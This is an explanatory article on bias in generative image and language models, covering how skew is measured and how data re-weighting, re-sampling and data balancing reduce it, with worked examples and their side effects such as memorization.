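# Debiasing generative models: what data re-weighting, adversarial debiasing and output filters fix, and what they cost

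## What is bias in a generative model, and where can it be corrected?

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of text or images and then produces new text or images on request. Many of these models show some groups of people far more often than others, or in different roles, without being asked to. Debiasing methods try to correct this. Data re-weighting changes how much each training example counts, adversarial debiasing changes what the model can encode about people while it trains, and output filters control which finished outputs reach the user.

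### Outputs as a distribution

Ask an image model for "a photo of a CEO" a thousand times and you get a thousand different pictures. The model holds a probability distribution over possible outputs x given a prompt c, written p(x | c), and each request draws one sample from it. A protected attribute is a characteristic such as gender, race, age or religion on which nobody should face unfair treatment. In an image it is simply a feature of the output, a(x). Adding up the probability of every output that shows a given group g gives that group's share:

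p(g | c) = Σ p(x | c), summed over all x with a(x) = g

Nobody can compute that sum directly for images. The usual way to estimate it, described in *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026), is to generate N images for one prompt, have a person or an attribute classifier (a model that guesses the group shown in an output) label each one, and take the proportion. With a hundred images, an estimated share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and mistakes by the classifier add further error.

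Suppose a training set holds 1,000 images captioned "CEO", 900 of men and 100 of women. Of these, 30% of the men and 80% of the women look under 40.

| | Looks under 40 | Looks 40 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Women | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

For the prompt "CEO", a model that reproduced this set exactly would show a man in 90% of images and someone who looks under 40 in 35%. A woman who looks 40 or older would appear in 2%.

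The numbers are made up, but both skews have counterparts in real data. Women held 31% of US chief executive jobs in 2023, according to the labour statistics used as a benchmark in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), so 10% is well below their actual share. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia and other sites. Women looked younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. The gap was widest in prestigious jobs, including chief executive, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*.

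### Harm in one output, bias across many

Each photograph of a 55-year-old male CEO in that set is a good answer to the prompt, and the problem appears only across the whole set. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction for language models. An instance harm, such as a slur, is visible in a single output, while a distributional harm appears only across many outputs. The paper's example is the sentence "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself. But if a model refers to doctors as men more often than as any other gender when the context leaves gender open, the pattern could be harmful. Distributional bias, or statistical skew, is a pattern of this kind.

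The sensible aim with slurs is to produce fewer of them, so counting the outputs that contain them is enough. Bias in how a model portrays doctors has to be measured by comparing groups over many samples, because no single portrayal is bad on its own.

### Who appears, how they appear, and whom the model serves well

The most familiar skew is in who appears in the output. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image models, using prompts for 20 occupations that didn't specify gender. Men made up 76.4% of the people. Their share was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in version 3 Medium. The skew also went beyond copying old stereotypes about men's and women's work. For example, women are 82% of social workers in the US but were 22% of those version 2.1 generated. In a small comparison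 on five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 produced a lower share of men than these older open models, though men were still the majority.

Naming a gender in the prompt determines who appears in the image, but not how they are portrayed. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested four image generators with paired prompts for a man and a woman in the same occupation. Each pair started from the same random noise, so that only the gender word differed. The images more often showed men working and holding the tools, and women standing idle, posing or filling a portrait frame. This posture gap vanished when the prompt named no occupation, which suggests that it comes from the pairing of gender with a job and not from gender alone. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, and the age gap was larger for better-paid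 jobs in three of the four generators.

Generated text can also portray men and women differently. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, now an old model, write résumés. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had almost a year less experience. A correction that only equalizes the number of men and women could leave such differences in place. For example, an image model could still produce 500 pictures of men at their desks and 500 of younger women smiling at the camera.

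A model can also handle text by or about one group less well than text by or about another. Rauh and colleagues call the absence of such unjustified gaps capability fairness. The attribute often belongs to the person writing the prompt, so counting the people shown in the output would not reveal the problem. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave current language models the same questions in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, once in Standard American English and once in African American Vernacular English. Every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned worse on the African American Vernacular English version. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, might have caused the gap because it splits the dialect into more pieces. Yang tested this by making nine smaller open models read character by character. The accuracy gap did not systematically shrink,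 so at least part of it probably comes from what the models learned.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reported that language models at the time did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for users with both. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces such gaps largely to training data that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

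A measured skew is an error only relative to a target distribution, the mix of groups that a correction aims for. Every correction has a target, even if its designers don't state it. For the CEO prompt, a target of equal shares would be 50% women, while one matching the US workforce would be 31%. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found that such targets mostly lack a stated justification. There is still no agreement on which target is right.

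### Why a model can be more skewed than its data

One would expect a model trained on the thousand CEO images to give back nine men in ten. Several audits pointed to something worse, which researchers call bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared an early Stable Diffusion (version 1.4) with LAION, the public collection of captioned web images behind it. Women made up 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, and only 10% of the engineers that the model generated. Their measure is the change in distance from an even split:

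A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women among the generated images, and T is the percentage among the training images. For engineers, the difference is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average across the occupations in the study was 12.57 points.

Most of this was an artifact of the comparison. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions gave the gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics, but only 30% of the images of male mechanics. The test prompts ("a photo of the face of an engineer") don't mention gender, so they should be compared with captions that don't mention it either. In images with such captions, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the output, so the 15-point difference disappears. Differences in word meaning caused further mismatches. "President" in a caption might refer to the head of a local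 business association, whereas the word alone in a prompt mostly produced someone who looked like the leader of a country.

| Training images compared with the outputs | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions without gender words that also resemble the prompts | 4.35 |
| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

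The model mostly mirrored its data, with a small remainder that Seshadri and colleagues could not explain. The first row is still the one people cite. Smith and colleagues give the engineer figures as their example of amplification but leave out the correction that accounts for them.

Adding pictures captioned "female CEO" raises the share of women in a data set, but it may do little to change what the model generates for the prompt "CEO" alone, because the model can learn the two phrases separately. Seshadri and colleagues did not test this, but it seems a fair inference from their numbers. The invented set avoids the problem by giving all 1,000 images the same caption.

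Some amplification is real, and part of it arises after training has finished. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until an image remains. At each step it usually applies guidance, which means making one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then pushing the result further in the direction of the difference:

guided prediction = s(x | c) + w · [s(x | c) − s(x)]

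The number w is the guidance scale. Users raise it to make images match the prompt more closely, but this reduces variety. Roos and colleagues kept trained models fixed and varied only settings like this one. The training sets had a known skew, such as digits on colour-coded backgrounds and faces in which age was correlated with gender. A low w could make the outputs less skewed than the training data, while a high w made them more skewed.

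A rough calculation with the CEO set shows why. In the ideal case, guidance favours outputs in proportion to p(x | c)^(1+w) / p(x)^w. Suppose guidance acts only on gender, and half the people in the model's full training data are men. With w = 1, male CEOs get a weight of 0.9² / 0.5 = 1.62 and female CEOs get 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02. The male share rises from 90% to almost 99%, with no change to the data or the trained network. Real samplers follow the formula only loosely, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figure.

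The number of denoising steps, like guidance, can affect bias. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait photo of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. More steps produced more men, even after the image-quality score had stopped improving. They guess that coarse steps introduce small numerical errors, which shift some images away from the most common result and towards rarer ones.

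They also warn that "amplification" must be measured against a baseline, and that authors choose different ones. Gupta and Brown report an average "amplification gap" of 20 to 31 points, measured against the American workforce. That figure combines the skew already present in web images with whatever the model adds, and the two need different fixes. Correcting skew in the data means changing the data. If the sampler is at fault, results may improve without perfectly balanced data, and a before-and-after test that also changes the sampler settings will lead readers to credit the wrong cause.

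### Where corrections act

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) sorts corrections by whether they are applied before training, during training, while the trained model generates text, or after it has finished.

Re-weighting addresses bias at the data stage by scaling the training loss of some examples, so that the model's mistakes on them count for more or less. Re-sampling serves the same purpose by repeating or dropping examples. In the CEO set, either method could make the 100 women count as much as the 900 men. Both require a training run and someone who knows which group each example belongs to.

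Adversarial debiasing changes the training process by adding a second network, the adversary, which is trained to predict the protected attribute from the main model's internal state or output. The main model is trained to make that prediction fail. In the example, the aim would be an internal representation of "CEO" from which the adversary cannot predict a gender.

Bias can be corrected during generation, for example by rewriting the prompt or steering the denoising steps. Chakraborty and colleagues built a sampler that steers the denoising. It follows the average of the predictions for "man" and "woman" during the first steps, when the picture's layout takes shape, then switches to the gender that the user requested. This cut their score for differences in pose, activity and objects by 79 to 97%, but reduced the age gap, which forms later, by only 29 to 40%.

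Output filtering is the last stage at which bias can be corrected. A filter checks finished outputs and then blocks, replaces or ranks them, without changing the model. Someone who rents access to a finished model can add a filter even if they can't see the model's data or internals.

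## How does re-weighting training data work, and how much bias does it remove?

Training a generative model lowers its average loss, which measures how badly the model fits the training examples. Pictures of men make up nine-tenths of the CEO set, so they dominate that average, and the model learns to produce mostly men. With the right weights on the losses, the average is the same as it would be for a balanced set.

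### Calculating the weights

Write ℓ(x) for the loss on example x, p_bias for the distribution behind the available data and p_ref for the wanted distribution. The goal is a low average loss under p_ref, but the examples come from p_bias. Multiplying and dividing by p_bias(x) gets around this:

Σ p_ref(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p_bias(x) · [p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)] · ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the biased data, with each loss multiplied by the ratio in brackets. That ratio is the importance weight:

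w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)

Pollsters do much the same thing when too few young people answer a survey. Re-weighting works only if the available data include at least some examples of everything in the target distribution. If the CEO set had contained no women, re-weighting could not have added them.

Giving men and women equal shares of a CEO set that is 90% men requires a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 for each man and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for each woman. A target that matches the US workforce gives weights closer to 1.

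| Target | Weight per man | Weight per woman | Weighted total, men | Weighted total, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.56 | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| 31% women | 0.77 | 3.1 | 690 | 310 |

If the training data has nine pictures of men for every picture of a woman, giving the two groups equal weight makes each picture of a woman count as much as nine pictures of men. Re-sampling reaches the same average by drawing each picture of a woman nine times as often as each picture of a man.

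### Getting the weights from a classifier

This calculation needs a gender label for every picture, which large web collections usually lack. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover et al., 2020) introduced a way to train generative models without these labels. It requires a second, much smaller collection, called the reference set, that has the desired mix of people.

The first step is to train a classifier to guess which set an image came from, using equal numbers from each. For an image x, the best possible classifier gives the reference set a probability of

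c(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_bias(x)]

Dividing this by the probability of the other answer gives the importance weight:

c(x) / [1 − c(x)] = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x) = w(x)

Suppose the reference set for the CEO example is half women. For a picture of a woman, the ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, that it came from the reference set. The odds are 5 to 1, so the weight is 5. For a picture of a man, the probability is 36% and the weight is 0.56. These are the same weights as before, calculated without labeling anyone's gender.

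The second step is to train the generative model on both sets together. Examples from the biased set get their estimated weights, and reference examples get a weight of 1.

The classifier picks up any difference between the two sets, so if the reference photographs happened to have better lighting, well-lit pictures in the biased set would gain weight too. Choi and colleagues derived a check on the classifier's accuracy, but it assumes the sets differ only in their proportions of each group.

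### Results on faces

Choi and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes. They used the labels only to build the training sets and score the results. Their generator was BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones.

The biased set was 90% women in the first setting and 80% women in the second, while the reference set was half women. The third setting combined gender with hair colour. Women with black hair made up 6.3% of the biased set and men with black hair 8.5%, while the reference set had equal shares of all four groups. Bias here means the distance between the group shares in the output and those in the reference set.

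| Biased set | Reduction in bias compared with equal weights | Reduction compared with a conditional model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Gender and black hair | 32.5% | 4.4% |

The equal-weights model trained on both sets with no correction. The conditional model also trained on both, with a tag showing which set each image came from, and then generated images using the reference tag. All the figures are averages over reference sets ranging from a tenth the size of the biased set to the same size.

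Even in the best setting, about half of the bias remained on average, though single batches could be much more balanced. One batch of 100 images from the re-weighted model in the 90% setting had 52 women and 48 men, while a batch from the equal-weights model had 67 women. With four groups, a batch of 100 had 37 women without black hair, against a target of 25, and 20 to 22 people from each of the other groups.

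Re-weighting lowered image quality slightly, but BigGAN produced no recognisable faces when trained on the reference set alone. The correction was almost perfect on very simple images. On pictures of coloured shapes, where the skewed attribute was floor colour, Choi and colleagues cut the bias score from 0.468 to 0.002.

Diffusion models have since replaced BigGAN. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) applied the method to them, again using CelebA. This time they corrected the dataset's actual skew, using a balanced reference set 5% of the dataset's size. They compared the plain weights of Choi and colleagues with a version that estimates a separate weight at each noise level and also adjusts the direction of each denoising step.

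| Training method | Women, not black hair | Men, not black hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 22.8 points |
| Plain weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 14.3 points |
| Weights by noise level | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 8.8 points |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 7.8 points |

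The last column, calculated from the others, is the percentage of images that would have to change group to make the shares equal. By this measure, plain weights removed 37% of the skew, and weights that vary with noise level removed 61%.

As the last row shows, a diffusion model trained on the small reference set alone produced faces with slightly more even shares than any of the weighted models did. The benefit of adding the large biased set was better image quality. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), the reference-only model scored 2.82 and the model with weights by noise level scored 2.40. In several of Kim and colleagues' other tests, errors in the plain weights made this score worse than it was with no weighting.

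### DALL·E 2 and the side effects of filtering

OpenAI used the same idea on DALL·E 2, a commercial image generator, to correct a skew that its own data cleaning had caused. According to a 2022 OpenAI post, the company ran classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned training images and deleted what they flagged, to keep the model from producing graphic violence or sexual content. It set the classifiers to miss as little as possible, accepting many false alarms. The filtering removed roughly 5% of the data, and most of the deleted images broke no rule.

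The company then trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

The filters looked only at images, but after filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions and "man" 6% less often. OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased themselves.

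Those percentages alone would hardly change the CEO example. Cutting 900 men by 6% and 100 women by 14% leaves 846 and 86, so the share of women falls from 10% to 9.2%. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger share of the images relevant to this prompt than they did on average. The post doesn't include counts for those images, so the size of the effect remains unexplained.

OpenAI used a simple example to explain re-weighting. Suppose a data set is half cat pictures and half dog pictures, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats now make up two-thirds of the remaining pictures. Doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance, as if each one appeared twice.

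To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data. The weight follows from its answer:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This calculation uses Choi and colleagues' formula, with the unfiltered data as the reference set.

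OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak, because a powerful one might learn exactly which images the filters delete. In the cat and dog example, filtering reduces 100 cats and 100 dogs to 50 cats and 25 dogs. Each surviving picture was one of 200 before filtering and is one of 75 after, so its exact weight is 75 / 200 = 0.375, whether it shows a cat or a dog. A perfect classifier would give every survivor that same weight and leave the imbalance between cats and dogs uncorrected.

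The classifier has to be too simple to distinguish the dog images that were kept from those that were deleted. Its output then reflects only that dog images have become rarer, so all the remaining ones get a higher weight. OpenAI got this effect with a linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption.

OpenAI reported that after fine-tuning with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples the company had found, but the post gives no count of men and women in the generated images. In the training data, when each caption was counted by the weight of its image, the drops in frequency for the two words shrank to about 1% and −1% (a slight rise).

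OpenAI wanted only to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, which already favoured men for "a ceo". It set aside the bias in the original data as a harder problem. In the CEO example, complete success would bring the share of women back to 10%.

For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and was meant to reduce the bias against generating women, whose pictures the broad filters had removed disproportionately. Fixing the filters seems better than estimating weights afterwards, since it keeps real pictures of women in the data instead of counting the remaining ones several times.

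The card has no before-and-after figure for this change, but it reports that people in DALL·E 3's images were disproportionately White, female and young by default. OpenAI dealt with that skew by having ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts.

### Balancing billions of images

The largest tests of data balancing used CLIP-style models, which match images with captions and do not generate anything, so the results apply to generators only by analogy. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained more than 150 of these models at Google DeepMind, each on a billion image-text pairs from the web.

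They separated two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, such as matching a picture of a random object with "man" more readily than with "woman". Association bias is a link between a group and something else, such as an occupation. The skew in the CEO set is an association bias.

Their algorithm gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1, and uses it as the probability of keeping the example. It looks for weights that meet two conditions as nearly as possible:

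average of q · (s − π) = 0

average of q · (s − π) · y = 0

Here, s is 1 if the example shows a woman and 0 if not, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the example involves a particular occupation. The first condition fixes the share of women overall, and the second fixes it within the occupation. To get equal shares in the CEO set, the algorithm could keep all 100 pictures of women and one in nine of the pictures of men, which would discard 800 of the 1,000 pictures. Across the whole web collection, however, balancing removed only about 10% of the examples.

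Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended heavily on the data used last, even when balanced data made up only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning may therefore remove a general preference for men but leave much of the link between men and particular jobs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start of training.

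They also tried to break indirect links. A model might still connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Removing the correlation between gender and a list of proxies, including computers and briefcases, reduced representation bias further. But association bias was worse than when they balanced the data without the proxies, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

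The clearest measurements come from SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, trained on 10 billion examples with and without balancing (proxies included). In the test, the model is given a random picture of a man and one of a woman, and has to pick which person has a given occupation. The score is the largest gap, across occupations, between how often it picks the man and how often it picks the woman.

| Test images | Without balancing | With balancing | Reduction |
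|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

Most of the association between gender and occupation survived. The balanced model did slightly better on general tests such as ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the earlier CLIP models, trained on less carefully selected data, balancing had improved image classification but, by removing many images of people, had made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient" without other corrections.

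Google DeepMind later used the technique in a released model, SigLIP 2, applying it to a collection of 10 billion images. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the same model size, representation bias fell from 35.5% in the original SigLIP to 7.3%. The original matched random images with men rather than women about 85% of the time, and SigLIP 2 does so about 57% of the time. The two models also differ in their training objectives and mix of languages, so the drop can't all be attributed to balancing. Differences in accuracy between income levels and world regions barely changed.

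Adding more data without balancing it does not reduce gender bias. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion examples of raw web data. Neither the general preference for "male" nor the link between gender and occupation was smaller with the larger dataset.

The missing labels are becoming less of an obstacle. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in a public web collection. These labels let researchers compare data and models directly. In a simple linear fit, how often men and women appeared alongside a word in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models.

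That suggests balancing could remove a good part of the bias in an image generator, though a correlation cannot show what would happen after retraining on balanced data. Balancing by ethnicity would also mean using less reliable labels. On a sample of 648 images, two human annotators agreed with each other about ethnicity only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier.

### Generators in 2025 and 2026

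Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developers of current image generators balance their training data. *SigLIP 2* names the method its developers used, but it describes an encoder, which turns images and text into numbers for other systems, rather than an image generator. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) points out that OpenAI has not released details of the image collections behind DALL·E. Without those details, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the model's design.

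Image generators still produce skewed outputs, whatever developers do to the data. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared faces from eight generators with the world's population. Only two, Kolors and Wan2.1, came reasonably close to an even gender split, and all eight were far from the world's racial mix. Excluding the most skewed model, between 23% and 74% of the faces, depending on the model, would have had to be of a different racial group to match the world's population.

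People who can't retrain a generator can apply importance weights while it produces images. *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models* (2025) uses a weight function to steer a trained diffusion model's denoising steps. In a demonstration on CelebA, a function derived from a classifier raised the probability of faces that the classifier labelled "man". The method still requires access to the denoising process.

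A model that generates each group in the right proportion may still draw or describe some groups worse than others. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) tested for this in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, using diffusion models that generate faces and small language models that write biographies. They compared men and women on precision (how much of the output falls within the range of real examples) and recall (how much of the real variety the output covers). They then fine-tuned the models with group weights and measured the gaps again.

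| Model | Precision gap before (points) | Precision gap after | Recall gap before | Recall gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face generator EDM, version VP | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Face generator EDM, version VE | 2.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 21.2 | 21.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 25.4 | 22.9 | 15.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3, pretrained | 20.9 | 19.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
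| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 22.3 | 20.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The gaps narrowed in both face generators, though unevenly, but mostly remained in the language models. Across all the experiments, how close a model came to the target shares was almost uncorrelated with how similar its output quality was for the two groups.

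## Why does re-sampling introduce artifacts?

Re-sampling and re-weighting add no new examples, which causes most of their side effects. A model may start copying the few examples that now count the most, and attributes that nobody meant to change can shift along with the corrected one. Weights that come from a classifier can also be badly wrong. Developers can avoid repetition by creating new examples, but those introduce other errors.

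### Counting the same hundred women five times

With equal shares in the CEO set (a weight of 5 per woman and 0.56 per man), half of the total weight rests on 100 pictures. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If every weight is 1, it equals the number of examples. In the CEO set, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360. An average over the weighted set is roughly as noisy as an average over 360 unweighted images. A target of 31% women reduces the effective sample size less, to 671.

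Changing the weights does not make the data more varied, because the set still contains the same 100 women in the same poses and offices.

Qin, Zheng and colleagues found in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (2023) that re-sampling can produce a worse diffusion model than no correction at all. They used CIFAR100-LT, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, where the most common class has about a hundred times as many images as the rarest. The class "worm" has only five images, according to *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025).

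| Training method | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Diversity score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.38 | 0.85 |
| Re-sampling to equal shares | 10.50 | 0.65 |
| Re-sampling by square root | 9.72 | 0.66 |
| Qin and colleagues' added loss | 6.26 | 0.91 |

Square-root re-sampling, a milder version that would make the CEO set 25% women, did barely better than full balancing. Each request in this test named the class, so there were no skewed shares to fix, and the scores reflect only quality and variety.

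Repeating a training image, or increasing its weight to the same effect, can also make a model copy it. DALL·E 2's predecessors sometimes reproduced training images. OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies, mostly of simple graphics. Every copied image had near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which cut the data by almost a quarter, and retrained the model. The retrained model produced no copies in the same search, and human evaluators slightly preferred its images.

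In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images, and deliberately included 64 of them between 2 and 800 times each. After 500,000 training steps, 16,605 of 50,000 generated images, about a third, were copies of those 64. By a rough count, the repeats made up only a fifth of the training data.

In another of their tests, with 10,000 training images and 144 added ones, the model copied an added image only if it appeared about eight times or more. Balancing the CEO set makes each woman appear nine times as often as each man, which is uncomfortably close to that threshold. The comparison is loose, though, because the threshold presumably depends on the data set's size and the length of training.

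Looking for copies in the output also misses some memorized images. López Amado and colleagues held the noise level fixed and repeatedly fed the denoiser its own output, which gradually changes ordinary images but not memorized ones. The test flagged as memorized between 22% and 88% of the added images that never appeared in 100,000 samples, depending on their source. The highest figure was for coloured digits, which looked least like the rest of the data.

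A model may copy rare training images even if they aren't repeated. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how far each training image lies from its ten nearest neighbours. Models copied the most isolated images most. As the training set grew, copying disappeared from dense regions before sparse ones. The 20 women over 40 in the CEO set would probably be in a sparse region.

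*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that a model trained on data with duplicates memorized the repeated images but still produced new ones from the rest. A re-weighted generator could therefore produce new images of men while copying its training images of women. Overall scores might not reveal this. Vérine and colleagues added noise and duplicates to only the images of men in a set of generated faces, and the overall quality and variety scores stayed close to those of a set in which both groups had mild defects.

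Duplication explains only part of this copying. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that many of the easiest images to extract appeared more than 100 times in the training data, but also that removing duplicates from CIFAR-10 reduced copying only modestly. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 copied training images even though its developers had removed at least some duplicates.

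One way to keep a diffusion model from copying its training images is to stop training earlier. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that a model starts producing good images after a roughly constant training time, while the time it takes to start copying grows in proportion to the number of training images. Training can safely stop between these two points.

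Different groups may have different windows between learning and memorization, so a single stopping time may not suit them all. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, studied a simplified model mathematically and then trained small generators on pairs of clothing types. In their theory, the model learns a rarer class later and memorizes it sooner. Changing the mix to close the gap in learning times widens the gap in memorization times. A class's internal variation mattered more than its frequency.

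There is some evidence against the idea that models memorize rare examples first. On synthetic data, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that models trained with rare classes memorized later than models trained with rare fine details. However, this timing is an average over all the memorized examples, so the rare ones may still have been memorized first.

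Dropping images of men avoids repetition. But keeping 100 men and 100 women leaves 200 images, fewer than the effective 360, and Bonnaire and colleagues' result implies that the model would start copying sooner with the smaller set. Qin and colleagues instead keep all the data and add a second loss, which penalizes the model when its prediction for an image changes too much under a randomly chosen class label. This lets the model apply structure learned from common classes to rare ones.

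*CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and Welfert, 2025) attributes poor images of rare classes to that kind of borrowing, and trains the model to keep its internal representations of the classes apart. Both papers report more varied images. Their tests used standard datasets that mostly show objects, so it is hard to guess which approach would do less harm to pictures of people.

### Other attributes move too

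In the CEO set, 80% of the women and 30% of the men look under 40. Equalizing the gender shares therefore raises the share of CEOs who look under 40 from 35% to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. Auditors who counted only men and women would miss this unintended change and consider the correction a complete success.

The size of the shift follows from a simple rule:

shift = change in women's share × (rate among women − rate among men)

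Here the effect is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, but it can also be tiny. CelebA's celebrity faces are 58% women, and by Kim and colleagues' figures about 20% of the women and 30% of the men have black hair. Balancing gender would therefore raise the share of black-haired people by less than one point. But Guilbeault and colleagues found that age and gender are strongly linked in online pictures, so a shift in age is a realistic worry for image generators.

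The remedy is to set weights for gender and age together. Suppose the target is half women, with 35% of each gender looking under 40. The weight is then 16.25 for a woman who looks 40 or over and 0.52 for a man who does.

| Correction to the CEO set | Women | Looks under 40 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% | 1,000 |
| Square-root weights | 25% | 42.5% | 800 |
| Match the US workforce | 31% | 45.5% | 671 |
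| Equal gender shares | 50% | 55% | 360 |
| Equal gender shares, ages held at 35% | 50% | 35% | 168 |

Correcting the age distribution removes more than half of the remaining effective sample. Twenty photographs now carry almost a third of the total weight, and the model is trained on each of them 31 times as often as on a photograph of an older man. Every further attribute divides the data into smaller groups, and some will be empty, which only new photographs can fix.

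### When the weights themselves are wrong

Estimating weights with a classifier, as Choi, Grover et al. do, works poorly if the two data sets barely overlap.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) illustrates the problem with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at m and −m. The true ratio between them at a point x is e^(2mx), so the classifier has to learn a slope of 2m. With m = 1, about 16% of the samples from each curve fall on the other curve's side of zero, and the classifier needs this overlap to estimate the slope. With m = 4, only about 1 in 30,000 do, so a thousand samples from each curve would very probably separate cleanly. Training would then push the slope towards infinity, making the estimated weights extremely large or small. The number of samples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with m².

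To fix this, they pass both data sets through an invertible network that maps them into a shared, more compact space, and train the classifier there. Because the network is invertible, the true ratios stay the same.

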